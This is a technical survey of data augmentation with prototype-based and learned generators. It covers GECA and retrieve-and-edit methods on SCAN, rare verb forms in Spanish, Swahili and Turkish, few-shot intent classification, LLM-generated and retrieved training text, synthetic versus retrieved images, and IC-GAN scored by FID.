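where $\tilde p$ is the generator's distribution. On SCAN, Akyürek and colleagues generate 400 examples. They set the share of generated data in training to only 1% for "jump" and 20% for "around right".

The filter suits "jump" because the word occurs in just one training command. In "around right", both words are common and only their combination is missing, which a test on single tokens can't detect. All the filtered samples the paper lists for this split contain "around right", so the filter probably checked for the combination as well.

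### A rule for swapping fragments

The main comparison is with GECA, a rule-based method introduced in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019). GECA treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur in the same context at least once. Given "The cat sang", "The wug sang" and "The cat daxed", it generates "The wug daxed", because "cat" and "wug" both occur between "The" and "sang". It doesn't generate "The sang daxed", because "cat" and "sang" never occur in the same context.

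Andreas splits an example into a fragment $f$ and the template $t$ that remains when the fragment is removed. The environment is the part of the template within a fixed number of tokens of the gap. If the training data contains $t_1/f_1$ and $t_2/f_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ have the same environment, and $f_1$ also occurs in another template $t_1'$, GECA generates $t_1'/f_2$. A fragment can have several pieces, so "picks … up" can replace "puts … down".

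In SCAN, a GECA fragment can include both a word and its action. The training examples "walk", with the action WALK, and "jump", with the action JUMP, both leave an empty template when the word and action are removed. GECA can therefore swap both pieces at once, turning "walk left twice" into "jump left twice" with the actions LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. For "around right", pairs such as "walk left" and "walk right" allow GECA to replace "left" and LTURN with "right" and RTURN, changing every left turn in the action sequence. In the "jump" split, GECA adds 395 examples to a training set of 12,620.

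Andreas points out that only three examples, the one-word commands "run", "walk" and "look", show that "jump" is interchangeable with other verbs. Without them, GECA would generate no new "jump" commands and the test score would fall to zero.

The rule is also wrong as a description of language, as Andreas acknowledges. In Mandarin, for example, *kěshì* and *dànshì* both mean "but", yet only *kěshì* can also mean "very" in some constructions. The rule fails more clearly in an artificial language whose valid strings have the form $a^n b^n$, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose the training set is ab, aabb and aaabbb, and GECA compares one token on each side of a fragment. GECA treats the fragments "ab" and "aab" as interchangeable because both appear between an a and a b, the first in aabb and the second in aaabbb. It then replaces the whole string ab with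 aab, which has one a too many.

The error arises because a fragment's fit depends on a count over the whole string, which a local comparison can't measure. Comparing entire templates, as Andreas did for SCAN, blocks this swap but also blocks useful swaps between sentences that differ elsewhere. A learned editor could in principle avoid the mistake, because it isn't restricted to a fixed window and recurrent networks can learn to match the two counts.

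Other researchers have found limits to GECA on larger or less regular data. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) reports that GECA was too slow to run on two larger datasets, and that a method that learns a grammar, and can therefore apply its rules recursively, got better results on both artificial and natural data. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) tested GECA on a version of SCAN in which commands refer to objects in a grid, and found that it made performance worse. GECA added scenes with a red square as the target, but it couldn't add the matching words to the command. Later methods change the substitution rule. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023), for instance, invents verbs such as "walk1".

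### Results on SCAN

The score is the share of test commands for which the whole action sequence is correct. All rows except the second use the final model of Akyürek and colleagues:

| Data added to the training set | "jump" | "around right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GECA, as first published | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GECA | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Generator without prototypes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One prototype, filtered | – | 0.17 |
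| Two prototypes, filtered | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Two prototypes, unfiltered | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The dash means that the filter rejected every sample.

Two prototypes are necessary here. With one, the editor never produced a usable "jump" command, presumably because no single prototype contains both "jump" and the structure of a longer command. For "around right", it often changed the command without changing the actions. In two of the four samples the paper lists, the command includes "around right" but every turn in the actions is to the left.

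With the same final model, GECA's rule still scores higher than the learned method, by 0.13 on "jump" and 0.23 on "around right". The published GECA scores are about equal to the learned method's because Andreas used a less accurate final model. GECA's lead is unsurprising, since the rule assumes that verbs are interchangeable, and they are in the templates that generate SCAN's commands.

The filter didn't help on SCAN. The unfiltered version scored slightly higher on both splits, although the difference on "around right" is smaller than the reported spread between runs. One likely reason is that prototype selection already favours "jump", because the length limit on second prototypes leaves mainly short commands and "jump" is one of the few one-word commands in the dataset.

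Akyürek and colleagues also changed one component at a time on the "jump" split, starting from the unfiltered version:

| Version | "jump" |
|---|---|
| Two prototypes, unfiltered | 0.88 |
| With an edit vector | 0.88 |
| Without copying | 0.00 |
| Direct inference | 0.57 |

Without copying, the editor has to write "jump" from its vocabulary in a position where it has never seen the word, and the final model gets nothing right.

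The edit vector's lack of effect is more informative here than in the work of Guu and colleagues, where noise in 600 dimensions left the vector almost no capacity. The SCAN vector has only 32 dimensions. With the same concentration of 25, samples have an average cosine of about 0.56 with the intended direction, and the vector's direction can carry up to about six nats, more than enough to identify any word in SCAN's small vocabulary. The vector probably makes no difference because the two prototypes already contain every token the editor needs.

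SCAN is a narrow test. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argues that success on it doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. Andreas found that GECA scored 0.87 on the "jump" split in the usual direction, but 0.67 when the model had to produce the command from the actions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the "jump" split to explain why a particular architecture generalises.

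### How incorrect examples can help

Many of the generated examples are wrong. Akyürek and colleagues checked 400 SCAN samples with a program and found that 74% of the new ones were exactly correct for "jump" and 40% for "around right". In one sample, the command is "jump left thrice and jump left thrice", but the first three actions are LOOK instead of JUMP. The final models were still correct on 87% and 75% of test commands, so they were more accurate than the generated examples they were trained on.

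Some of the errors are harmless because the command is malformed and will never appear in the test set, so it matters little what actions the model learns for it. Andreas observed the same with GECA, which generates many examples unrelated to the test.

Other errors affect only part of the sequence. In the "jump left thrice" example, the second half is correct and still shows how "jump" combines with "left" and "thrice". Akyürek and colleagues also suggest that the incorrect labels may act as mild regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

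The remaining examples are correct, and a small number of them may be enough. The final model has already learned what "twice", "after" and "left" do from thousands of original examples. It lacks evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, which a few correct commands can provide. Wrong examples contradict both the correct ones and one another, so the simplest pattern that fits most of the data is still the right one. Andreas reports that GECA generated only 5% of the "jump" test examples and 1% of the "around right" ones. This supports the explanation, because the final model must have produced nearly all of its correct answers without seeing them in training.

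### Why augmentation beats direct inference

Direct inference, in which the editor answers the test commands itself, scored 0.57, compared with 0.88 when the same editor was used to make training data. Both approaches use the same examples and networks of the same size, so neither extra data nor extra capacity explains the difference.

One advantage of augmentation is that the system can reject unsuitable prototypes and keep only the editor's most confident outputs. In direct inference, by contrast, the editor has to produce an output for every test command.

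The other advantage is that the final model can correct the editor's errors. Three examples from Akyürek and colleagues show how:

- For "walk twice after jump twice", the correct actions are JUMP JUMP WALK WALK. Direct inference gave JUMP JUMP JUMP WALK, and the generated training data contained the same mistake. The final model still got it right.
- "Run right after jump twice" wasn't in the generated data. Direct inference gave LOOK LOOK RTURN JUMP, which has the right structure but the wrong verbs. The final model gave the correct JUMP JUMP RTURN RUN.
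- For "jump left and jump around right", direct inference turned left throughout. The generated data included a correct version, and the final model turned the right way.

In the second example, the editor seems to have taken the structure from a prototype without replacing all of its verbs correctly. The final model has no prototype to copy from, so it can't make this kind of mistake. It also takes less computation to run because it doesn't search for neighbours or compare candidates. At this scale, training the editor, generating the examples and training the final model took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

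The comparison covers only one split of one artificial dataset. It also depends on a final model that can learn the task once it sees suitable examples, as an LSTM can on SCAN.

### Rare verb forms in three languages

Natural language has exceptions and irregular spellings that a substitution rule handles badly, so Akyürek and colleagues also tested their method on Spanish, Swahili and Turkish word forms from the SIGMORPHON 2018 shared task. Given an inflected word, the model must produce its dictionary form and grammatical tags. For the Turkish word *düşündüler* ("they thought"), the answer is *düşünmek* ("to think") with seven tags, including those for past tense, third person and plural.

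Each training set has 1,000 words, with exactly eight in the past tense and eight in the future. The results may depend on which past and future words are chosen, so the experiment uses five different selections for each language. Separate test sets of 100 words cover the past tense, the future tense and all other forms. The editor generates in the easier direction, from the dictionary form and tags to the inflected word, and the system then reverses each example for the final model. The system adds 180 generated examples to each training set.

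The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model predicts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 gives a lot of partial credit. If the model analyses *düşündüler* correctly except that it labels the tense as present, seven of its eight predicted items are correct (counting the dictionary form as one item), and its F1 is 0.875. A model could therefore get a high F1 on past-tense verbs without ever recognising the past tense.

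The F1 scores on past and future forms were:

| Data used in training | Spanish | Swahili | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Original, with rare forms given more weight | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| GECA, unfiltered | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GECA, filtered | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Generator without prototypes, filtered | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| One prototype, filtered | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
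| Two prototypes, filtered | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GECA and one prototype, filtered | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In Swahili, the one-prototype method raised F1 on rare word forms from 0.75 to 0.85, which removes 40% of the error. No method changed the scores on other word forms by more than 0.02.

The filter matters much more here than on SCAN. Akyürek and colleagues found that without it, the generators produced almost no examples with rare tags. Giving more weight to the 16 original rare forms had little effect, so the final model needed both new examples and more emphasis on the rare tenses.

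Prototypes matter less in Swahili, Spanish and Turkish than on SCAN. A filtered generator without prototypes accounts for 0.09 of the 0.10 gain in Swahili, about two-thirds of the gain in Spanish and half in Turkish. The further improvement from one prototype is statistically significant in Spanish and Turkish but not in Swahili. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the filtered examples help partly by making the final model more likely to predict rare tags. This would help even if many of the examples were inaccurate.

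Of 50 Turkish samples that the researchers checked by hand, only 14% of the new ones were exactly correct. A common error was a mismatch between the word and its tags, such as a future tag on a form that isn't in the future tense. Many of the incorrect analyses are still mostly right, which is enough to help when performance is measured by F1.

In this test, one prototype scored higher than two in all three languages. The difference is highly significant in Swahili but not significant in Spanish. In Turkish the p-value is 0.01, which would not be significant after correcting for the 36 pairs of systems compared. A second prototype may not have helped because one past-tense verb already shows the editor both the ending and the tags, and the editor can write a new stem from familiar letters. On SCAN, "jump" is a single token that the editor can only copy, so the editor needs one prototype for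 the word and another for the structure.

Combining GECA with one prototype gave the best results in Spanish and Turkish, so each method seems to supply some useful examples that the other doesn't.

Akyürek and colleagues also scored words whose exact set of tags never appeared in training. Among past and future forms, the one-prototype method raised F1 on these words from 0.72 to 0.83 in Swahili, from 0.63 to 0.69 in Spanish and from 0.68 to 0.75 in Turkish. GECA with the filter reached 0.79, 0.67 and 0.73 respectively. The improvement therefore extends to new combinations of tags, the compositional part of the task.

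### Varying the number of rare examples

The lead over GECA is less consistent than the main results suggest. The appendix repeats the experiment with four and sixteen examples of each rare tense, and adds exact-match scores, which count an analysis as correct only if every part of it is. Both methods in this table use the filter:

| Language | Examples per tense | F1, GECA | F1, one prototype | Exact match, GECA | Exact match, one prototype |
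|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| | 8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | 16 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Swahili | 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| | 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| | 16 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Turkish | 4 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | 8 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The learned one-prototype method leads in every comparison only in Swahili. In Spanish, GECA has the higher exact-match score at all three sizes, even though the researchers tuned the learned method's settings on Spanish data. In Turkish, the learned method leads with four and eight examples but falls behind with sixteen, where its exact-match score is lower than the 0.40 of a model with no added data. Exact-match scores typically vary by 0.03 to 0.08 between selections of rare examples, so the smaller differences may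 be due to chance.

The two-prototype method did relatively better as the number of rare examples grew. With four rare examples per tense in Turkish, its exact-match score was 0.07, the same as with no added data. With sixteen, its exact-match score was 0.43, and its F1 of 0.81 was the highest of the methods tested at that size.

The models are also far from reliable on the rare tenses when scored by exact match. With eight examples per tense, the best Swahili model reached an F1 of 0.85 but analysed only 35% of the words completely correctly, up from 15% without augmentation.

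## Augmenting small real datasets

In the tests on rare tenses, the editor was trained only on 1,000 words. When a category has few examples, it can also help to use categories with more examples from the same dataset, and a network already trained on other text. *Neural Data Augmentation via Example Extrapolation* (Lee, Guu and colleagues, 2021) uses both.

### One more example of the same kind

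A voice assistant might have 100 example requests for each of its old functions but only ten for a new one. Lee and colleagues train an editor on the old functions. At each training step, they give the editor K example requests for one function as prototypes and train it to write another of that function's example requests. The prototypes might be "Check my car's tire pressure", "Should I pump my tires" and "What's the air level in my tires", and the target "Are my tires under-inflated".

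If $D_s$ is the set of examples in category $s$, the editor learns to increase

$$\sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{e \in D_s} \mathbb{E}_{e_1, \dots, e_K}\left[\log p(e \mid e_1, \dots, e_K)\right]$$

where $p(s)$ is the weight of the category and the prototypes $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are a random draw from the rest of $D_s$. This is close to the pairwise objective of Guu and colleagues, with the whole category as the neighbourhood and several prototypes instead of one. After training, the editor receives K requests for the new function and writes more of them. A final model then trains on the real and generated examples together.

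The editor is given the prototypes without their category's name. If every prototype were labelled "tire_pressure", the editor could learn to generate such requests from the label alone. That would work in training but fail on a new category, whose label was not in the training data. Without a label, the editor has to use what the prototypes have in common. In one demonstration, the prototypes included "start the wug machine", "wug my living room" and "stop cleaning", and the editor generated "let's start wugging".

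Lee and colleagues compared this with duplication, which repeats the few real examples until the category is as large as a typical well-covered one. Generation adds examples up to the same size. They used three tasks:

- CLINC150 has 150 kinds of request in ten domains, and each run leaves one domain with few examples.
- SNIPS has seven kinds of request, and the model also has to mark details such as places and times.
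- FewRel-Open asks for the relation between two marked items in a sentence, such as cause and effect, with all the relations in the dataset as possible answers.

The scores on the categories with few examples were:

| Task and measure | Original data | Duplication | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, accuracy | 93.7 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| CLINC150, macro F1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 80.4 |
| SNIPS, accuracy on the kind of request | 74.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 |
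| SNIPS, F1 on the details | 70.0 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| FewRel-Open, accuracy | 64.5 | 62.5 | 70.7 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the separate categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. On CLINC150, macro F1 rose by 16 points, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. An accuracy of 94.4% and a macro F1 of 64.5 can't both describe the same 15 categories, because the model made too few errors to pull their average F1 down that far. The average probably also includes every other category that the model wrongly predicted, each with an F1 of zero. If so, generation reduced the number of these extra categories from seven or eight to about three. The SNIPS result is better evidence, since the share of misclassified requests fell from 20% to 6%.

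The generated SNIPS examples were nonetheless the worst of the three sets. One example generated as a restaurant booking was "play me something close by neylandville", which mixes in a request for music. Lee and colleagues suspect that seven kinds of request are too few for the editor to learn the general skill of continuing a set of examples.

### What the editor needs

With one prototype (K = 1), the method amounts to paraphrasing, and on CLINC150 it did no better than the original data or duplication. With two prototypes, accuracy on the rare categories exceeded both baselines, and more prototypes raised it further. The same few real examples were available to the editor in every case, so the improvement came from conditioning on several at once. A single request doesn't show which of its parts can vary. Given requests for help with Spanish, French, English, Chinese and Japanese, the editor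 generated requests about languages. When some of the prototypes mentioned maths, physics and Java instead, it generated "can you teach me history".

Hiding all the label names raised intent accuracy on the SNIPS validation data from 95.9% to 96.6% but lowered slot F1 from 79.4 to 76.7. A pretrained network can presumably use a label such as "artist" to fill in a suitable artist.

Pretraining the editor mattered far more. The editor is T5, an encoder-decoder trained on a large body of text before it sees the task. On the FewRel-Open validation data, the final model scored 65.7% on the rare relations with no added data and 69.2% with examples from T5-XL, the largest editor tested. Examples from the next smaller T5 lowered the score to 63.5%, and those from an even smaller one lowered it to 55.3%. Examples from a T5-XL editor without pretraining lowered it to 46.2%, so a poor generator can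 do much more harm than duplication.

The final model in the main results also starts from T5-XL and trains on all the real data that the editor uses, so the editor has no source of information that the final model lacks. Its examples must help the final model apply that information to the rare category, which ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples does less well.

Some generated sentences will be false, such as one in which the sun sets in the east. Lee and colleagues argue that this does little harm in relation extraction, where the model should recognise a stated relation whether or not it is true. They still advise having people check the data before it is used in a working product.

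### Learning which parts to swap

When outputs have a clear structure, a system can build new examples entirely from pieces of old ones. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends GECA's fragment swapping to pieces of any length. For example, the method can replace "largest" with "largest city in the smallest" to turn "What is the population of the largest state?" into "What is the population of the largest city in the smallest state?", and it makes the matching change in the database query.

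The method first groups words that occur in similar contexts, so "largest" and "smallest" share a class. It then gives a span of words $w_p, \dots, w_q$ the class

$$\Pi(w_p, \dots, w_q) = \big(\pi(w_p),\, \pi(w_q)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the class of a single word. Two spans are interchangeable if their first words share a class and their last words do too. Each span must also be a connected piece of the sentence's tree structure, which rules out fragments such as "the yard ate the cake" from a sentence where a bird in the yard did the eating.

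Random substitution produces mostly easy examples. Li and colleagues therefore add a network that learns which span to remove and which to insert. They train this network to maximize the final model's loss and the final model to minimize it, so training concentrates on combinations that the final model still gets wrong.

Both versions were tested on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography. In the harder split, none of the test set's query templates appear in the 519 training examples. Two earlier rules are SUBS, which swaps subtrees, and LexSym, which swaps single words. BART is a pretrained encoder-decoder.

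| Method | Distinct examples it can create | Accuracy, recurrent network | Accuracy, BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| GECA | 2,028 | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| SUBS | 20,564 | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| LexSym | 28,520 | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Random component substitution | 99,604 | 81.4% | 89.5% |
| Learned component substitution | – | 82.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the earlier rules. Averaged over three runs, random component substitution scores 1.2 points higher than the best of them with either network, and learning which substitutions to make adds another 0.8 points with one network and 0.2 with the other. GECA is also at a disadvantage, because the other methods use annotated trees that link parts of the question to parts of the query. When training and test questions come from a random split, BART gains only 0.4 points from component substitution, so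 the method helps mainly with new combinations.

Li and colleagues also trained on samples of 50, 100 and 200 GeoQuery examples, and component substitution beat GECA, SUBS and LexSym at all three sizes. This test used the random version, so it doesn't show whether learned selection helps when data are that scarce. The learned version has to use the same few examples to estimate which combinations are difficult.

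The best evidence for learned selection comes from SCAN, in splits designed to make the combinations in training and test as different as possible. On one of them, a recurrent network's accuracy was 74.0% when substitutions were selected at random and 80.2% with learned selection. *Learning to Substitute Spans towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports the same averages, with standard deviations of 10.2 and 1.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. A breakdown by command is more suggestive, with an error rate of 76.8% for random selection and 40.2% for learned selection on commands containing "walk around right", the most difficult of three phrases examined.

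### Examples written by large language models

A large language model can write new examples from a few prototypes in its prompt, with no editor to train. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses "retrieval-augmented data augmentation" for systems that first look up relevant material and add it to the prompt. These systems usually filter the results, for instance by keeping only those that a strong model labels with high confidence.

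Retrieval can also filter generated examples. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), a model reads sample contract clauses with an acceptable and an unacceptable revision of each, then writes more such examples. The system retrieves the neighbours of each new revision and discards the revision if most of its neighbours have a different label. About 27,000 revisions remained after filtering. Such a filter can also reject a correct example because it is unusual, and unusual examples may be the most useful.

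More generally, *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) notes that raising the sampling temperature makes synthetic examples more varied but can make their labels less accurate, while a model trained on examples with too little variety may overfit.

Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared generating new text with reusing real text. The reuse method takes an example from a rare category, finds a point between its vector and that of a neighbour in the same category, and returns the real training text closest to that point, so it adds only repeats. The most elaborate generator, CIEGAD, groups each category into clusters, shows a language model real texts from a cluster, asks for texts that lie between or beyond them, and has the model grade the results. Each method doubled a training set of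 5,000 examples. The table gives macro F1 for three of the seven datasets, all for emotion classification. The columns are ordered by the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest categories.

| Added examples | Emo (9 to 1) | GoEmotions-13 (16 to 1) | GoEmotions-28 (528 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| Reused neighbours | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Real texts with random punctuation | 0.869 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
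| Paraphrases by a language model | 0.823 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
| Written from the category name alone | 0.832 | 0.522 | 0.232 |
| CIEGAD | 0.821 | 0.521 | 0.229 |

Every language-model method in the table did worse than reuse. CIEGAD also did no better than writing from the category name, so its prototypes did not visibly help.

Much of the large gain from reuse over no augmentation may, however, come from longer training. The classifier made three passes over its training data, so doubling the data doubled the number of training updates, from about 470 to 940. Random punctuation, which adds almost no information, worked nearly as well as reuse. Comparisons among the augmentation methods are safer, because they all had about the same number of updates.

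Across methods, the share of distinct texts correlated only weakly with macro F1 (−0.17), so it didn't explain which methods did well. The reused texts had the lowest share of any method, at 58% to 61%. A wider vocabulary correlated with better results (0.51), and longer texts with worse ones (−0.34). Texts written from the category name alone were two to four times as long as real ones.

Inoshita attributes the language models' poor results to generated texts that don't match their assigned category. The evidence for this is indirect. Many generated examples form clusters away from the real data in a two-dimensional map of the text vectors, but nobody checked their labels by hand. Inoshita also concludes that a better model wouldn't close the gap, but the results don't support this. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B raised CIEGAD's score on GoEmotions-28 from 0.229 to 0.281, which is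 statistically indistinguishable from the 0.292 for reuse. Both models are also small, and today's best models are far stronger.

On GoEmotions-28, generation's one advantage was on six very rare emotions, including grief and relief, which the classifier occasionally identified correctly in test examples with CIEGAD but never with reuse. Reuse was better for categories with 20 to 250 real examples, and above that the method made little difference.

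### Does generation help more when data are scarcer?

Inoshita varied the size of the training set on GoEmotions-13 and reports that CIEGAD is the best method up to 1,000 examples:

| Real training examples | Reused neighbours | CIEGAD |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.380 |
| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.521 |

CIEGAD's leads in the first two rows are smaller than the variation between runs. With 500 real examples, the classifier also received fewer than 100 training updates and learned almost nothing with any method. Only the last row shows a clear difference, which favors reuse.

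*Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Many of the examples the language model generated fell among real examples of other categories, so the method keeps or favours those close to real examples of their own category. With ten real examples per category, macro F1 was 72.1, compared with 67.2 for SMOTE, which creates new points by interpolating between real ones. The benefit was smaller with 50 examples per category. Averaged over all settings, the best version beat SMOTE by 2.6 points. But SMOTE was a weak baseline. Using no augmentation beat it by 0.6 points, so the best version's average gain over the original data was about 2 points.

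In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025), another test on GoEmotions, duplication also did poorly, easing the imbalance only slightly. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, worked best. This method draws on what a translation system learned from its own training data, so its success doesn't show that rewriting alone is enough.

### Synthetic images and the images behind them

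Everything a generator produces derives from its training data and its prompt. It might still usefully turn that data into suitable examples, but a fair test would compare them with suitable examples taken directly from the data. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. The model generates images from text and was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images.

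Researchers built two training sets for each of five classification tasks. For the first, they generated images of every category with Stable Diffusion. For the second, they retrieved real images from LAION-2B whose caption contained the category's name, or whose image or caption was close to it in a learned vector space. They filtered both sets in the same way and used them to fine-tune CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

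Retrieved images did as well as synthetic ones or better on all five tasks. The difference was largest for aircraft models. A simple classifier, trained on CLIP's image vectors from the task's own training set, was 64.9% accurate before CLIP was fine-tuned, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 synthetic images and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. By this measure, it took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Without the classifier, CLIP's accuracy was still lower with those 500,000 synthetic images (28.9%) than with the 15,000 retrieved ones (39.5%).

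The version of CLIP in this experiment had been trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved images were already in its training data. Much of their value must therefore have come from concentrating training on the relevant ones and attaching category labels.

Geng and colleagues suggest that synthetic images did poorly because of visual artefacts, such as blurred edges, and wrong content. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the synthetic ones often had a different arrangement. To separate the two effects, they added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduces artefacts but, at moderate noise levels, keeps the content. Any amount of this lowered accuracy for aircraft, while for ImageNet, whose categories are broader, accuracy fell only when the noise was fairly strong. Even strongly altered images, which still had the engines in the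 right place, were better training data than fully synthetic ones, so wrong content matters as well.

Adding synthetic images to the full set of retrieved aircraft images also lowered accuracy. The study covers only three early versions of Stable Diffusion and one way of adapting CLIP. Newer generators may make fewer of these errors. Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data are private.

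### When synthetic images overtake real ones

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, reached a more favourable result with the same generator. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the real images of the target dataset. They then trained image classifiers on synthetic images alone, on real images alone or on both:

| Dataset | Real images | Synthetic, same number | Synthetic, larger number | Real and synthetic |
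|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (10 categories) | 93.0% | 90.5% | Overtakes real at 2.5 times the size | 95.1% |
| ImageNet100 (100 categories) | 86.3% | 80.0% | Overtakes real at 6.5 times the size | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 categories) | 79.6% | 70.9% | 76.0% at 10 times the size | 79.9% |

On ImageNet-1K, a classifier trained on synthetic images did worse than one trained on real images, even when the synthetic set was ten times the size. But it did better on sketches (29.2% against 28.1%), artistic renditions (41.0% against 39.4%) and deliberately difficult photographs (11.3% against 8.1%).

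The method is close to retrieve-and-edit. Stable Diffusion normally starts from pure noise, but Yuan and colleagues start it from an encoded real image, which serves as the prototype. This change produced most of the improvement over plain Stable Diffusion. It alone raised accuracy on ImageNette from 79.8% to 88.0%, and the other changes together brought it to 90.5%. On ImageNet100, it accounted for 10.3 of the 14 points gained. Editing real images instead of generating from scratch may be why adding synthetic images to real ones helped here but hurt in the aircraft test.

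These results are consistent with those of Geng and colleagues, because the baselines differ. The synthetic images benefit from what Stable Diffusion learned from its web-scale training data, while the classifier trained on real images has only the target dataset to learn from. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether adding retrieved web images would have worked better.

### Which comparisons isolate generation

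Generated examples can appear to help because they give rare categories more weight, because the generator has pretraining knowledge that the alternative lacks, or because there are simply more examples. The main comparisons differ in which of these they rule out:

| Comparison | Rules out reweighting | Rules out pretraining knowledge | Rules out extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: generated or duplicated text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
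| Li and colleagues: substitution or no added data | No | Yes | No |
| Inoshita: generated or reused text | Partly | No | Yes |
| Geng and colleagues: synthetic or retrieved images, equal numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues: many synthetic or fewer real images | Yes | No | No |

In Inoshita's comparison, the language models did worse despite the advantage of pretraining knowledge, which strengthens the result. The two comparisons that rule out all three explanations have opposite results, probably because they compare generation with different alternatives. In one, a good generator beats duplication, which can only repeat a handful of examples. In the other, the generator loses to retrieval from LAION-2B, which supplies thousands of different real images. None of the text studies here includes the equivalent test, which would compare a language model's examples with real sentences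 retrieved from its own training data.

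## Images and molecules

Yuan and colleagues started an existing image generator from an encoded real image. Other generators learn from the start to use stored images. *Instance-Conditioned GAN* (Casanova, Careil and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, IC-GAN.

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In IC-GAN, both networks also receive the features of a training image, the prototype. These features are 2,048 numbers from a separate network trained to recognise similar images. The system compares features to find each image's nearest neighbours, usually 50 for ImageNet.

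Let $h_i$ be the features of prototype $i$, $A_i$ its set of neighbours and $z$ the noise. Training solves

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{i,\; x \in A_i}\left[\log D(x, h_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{i,\, z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z, h_i), h_i)\right)\right]$$

The discriminator's real examples are the prototype's neighbours, so the generator learns to produce images that could belong among them but need not closely match the prototype. When the prototype was a landscape with a castle, the generated landscapes had no castle, probably because most of the neighbours had none.

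Like Guu and colleagues, Casanova and colleagues start from kernel density estimation and average over prototypes. The number of neighbours acts as the kernel's width. Large neighbourhoods gave better results when few prototypes were stored, because each prototype had to cover more of the data, while small neighbourhoods did better when many were stored.

### Scoring images

A GAN gives no likelihood, so researchers usually score image generators with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through an image classifier called Inception, fit a multivariate bell curve to each set of features, and measure how far apart the two curves are:

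$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) features. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If both sets have a mean of 5 but the standard deviation is 2 for the real features and 1 for the generated ones, FID is 1, so a lack of variety raises the score. Lower is better, but a generator that returned its training images unchanged would have an excellent FID, so the score can't detect copying.

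On ImageNet without category labels, IC-GAN scored 10.4 at a resolution of 64 pixels, compared with 16.9 for a GAN of the same size without prototypes. At 128 pixels, the scores were 13.2 and 25.3.

Casanova and colleagues generated these images from only 1,000 stored prototypes, which they chose by clustering. The 1,000 photographs had an FID of 41.8, so generation added a good deal beyond the stored images. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because FID tends to be higher for smaller samples, and the generated set had 50,000 images. Storing more prototypes brought no noticeable improvement, much as a small set of sentences was enough for He and colleagues.

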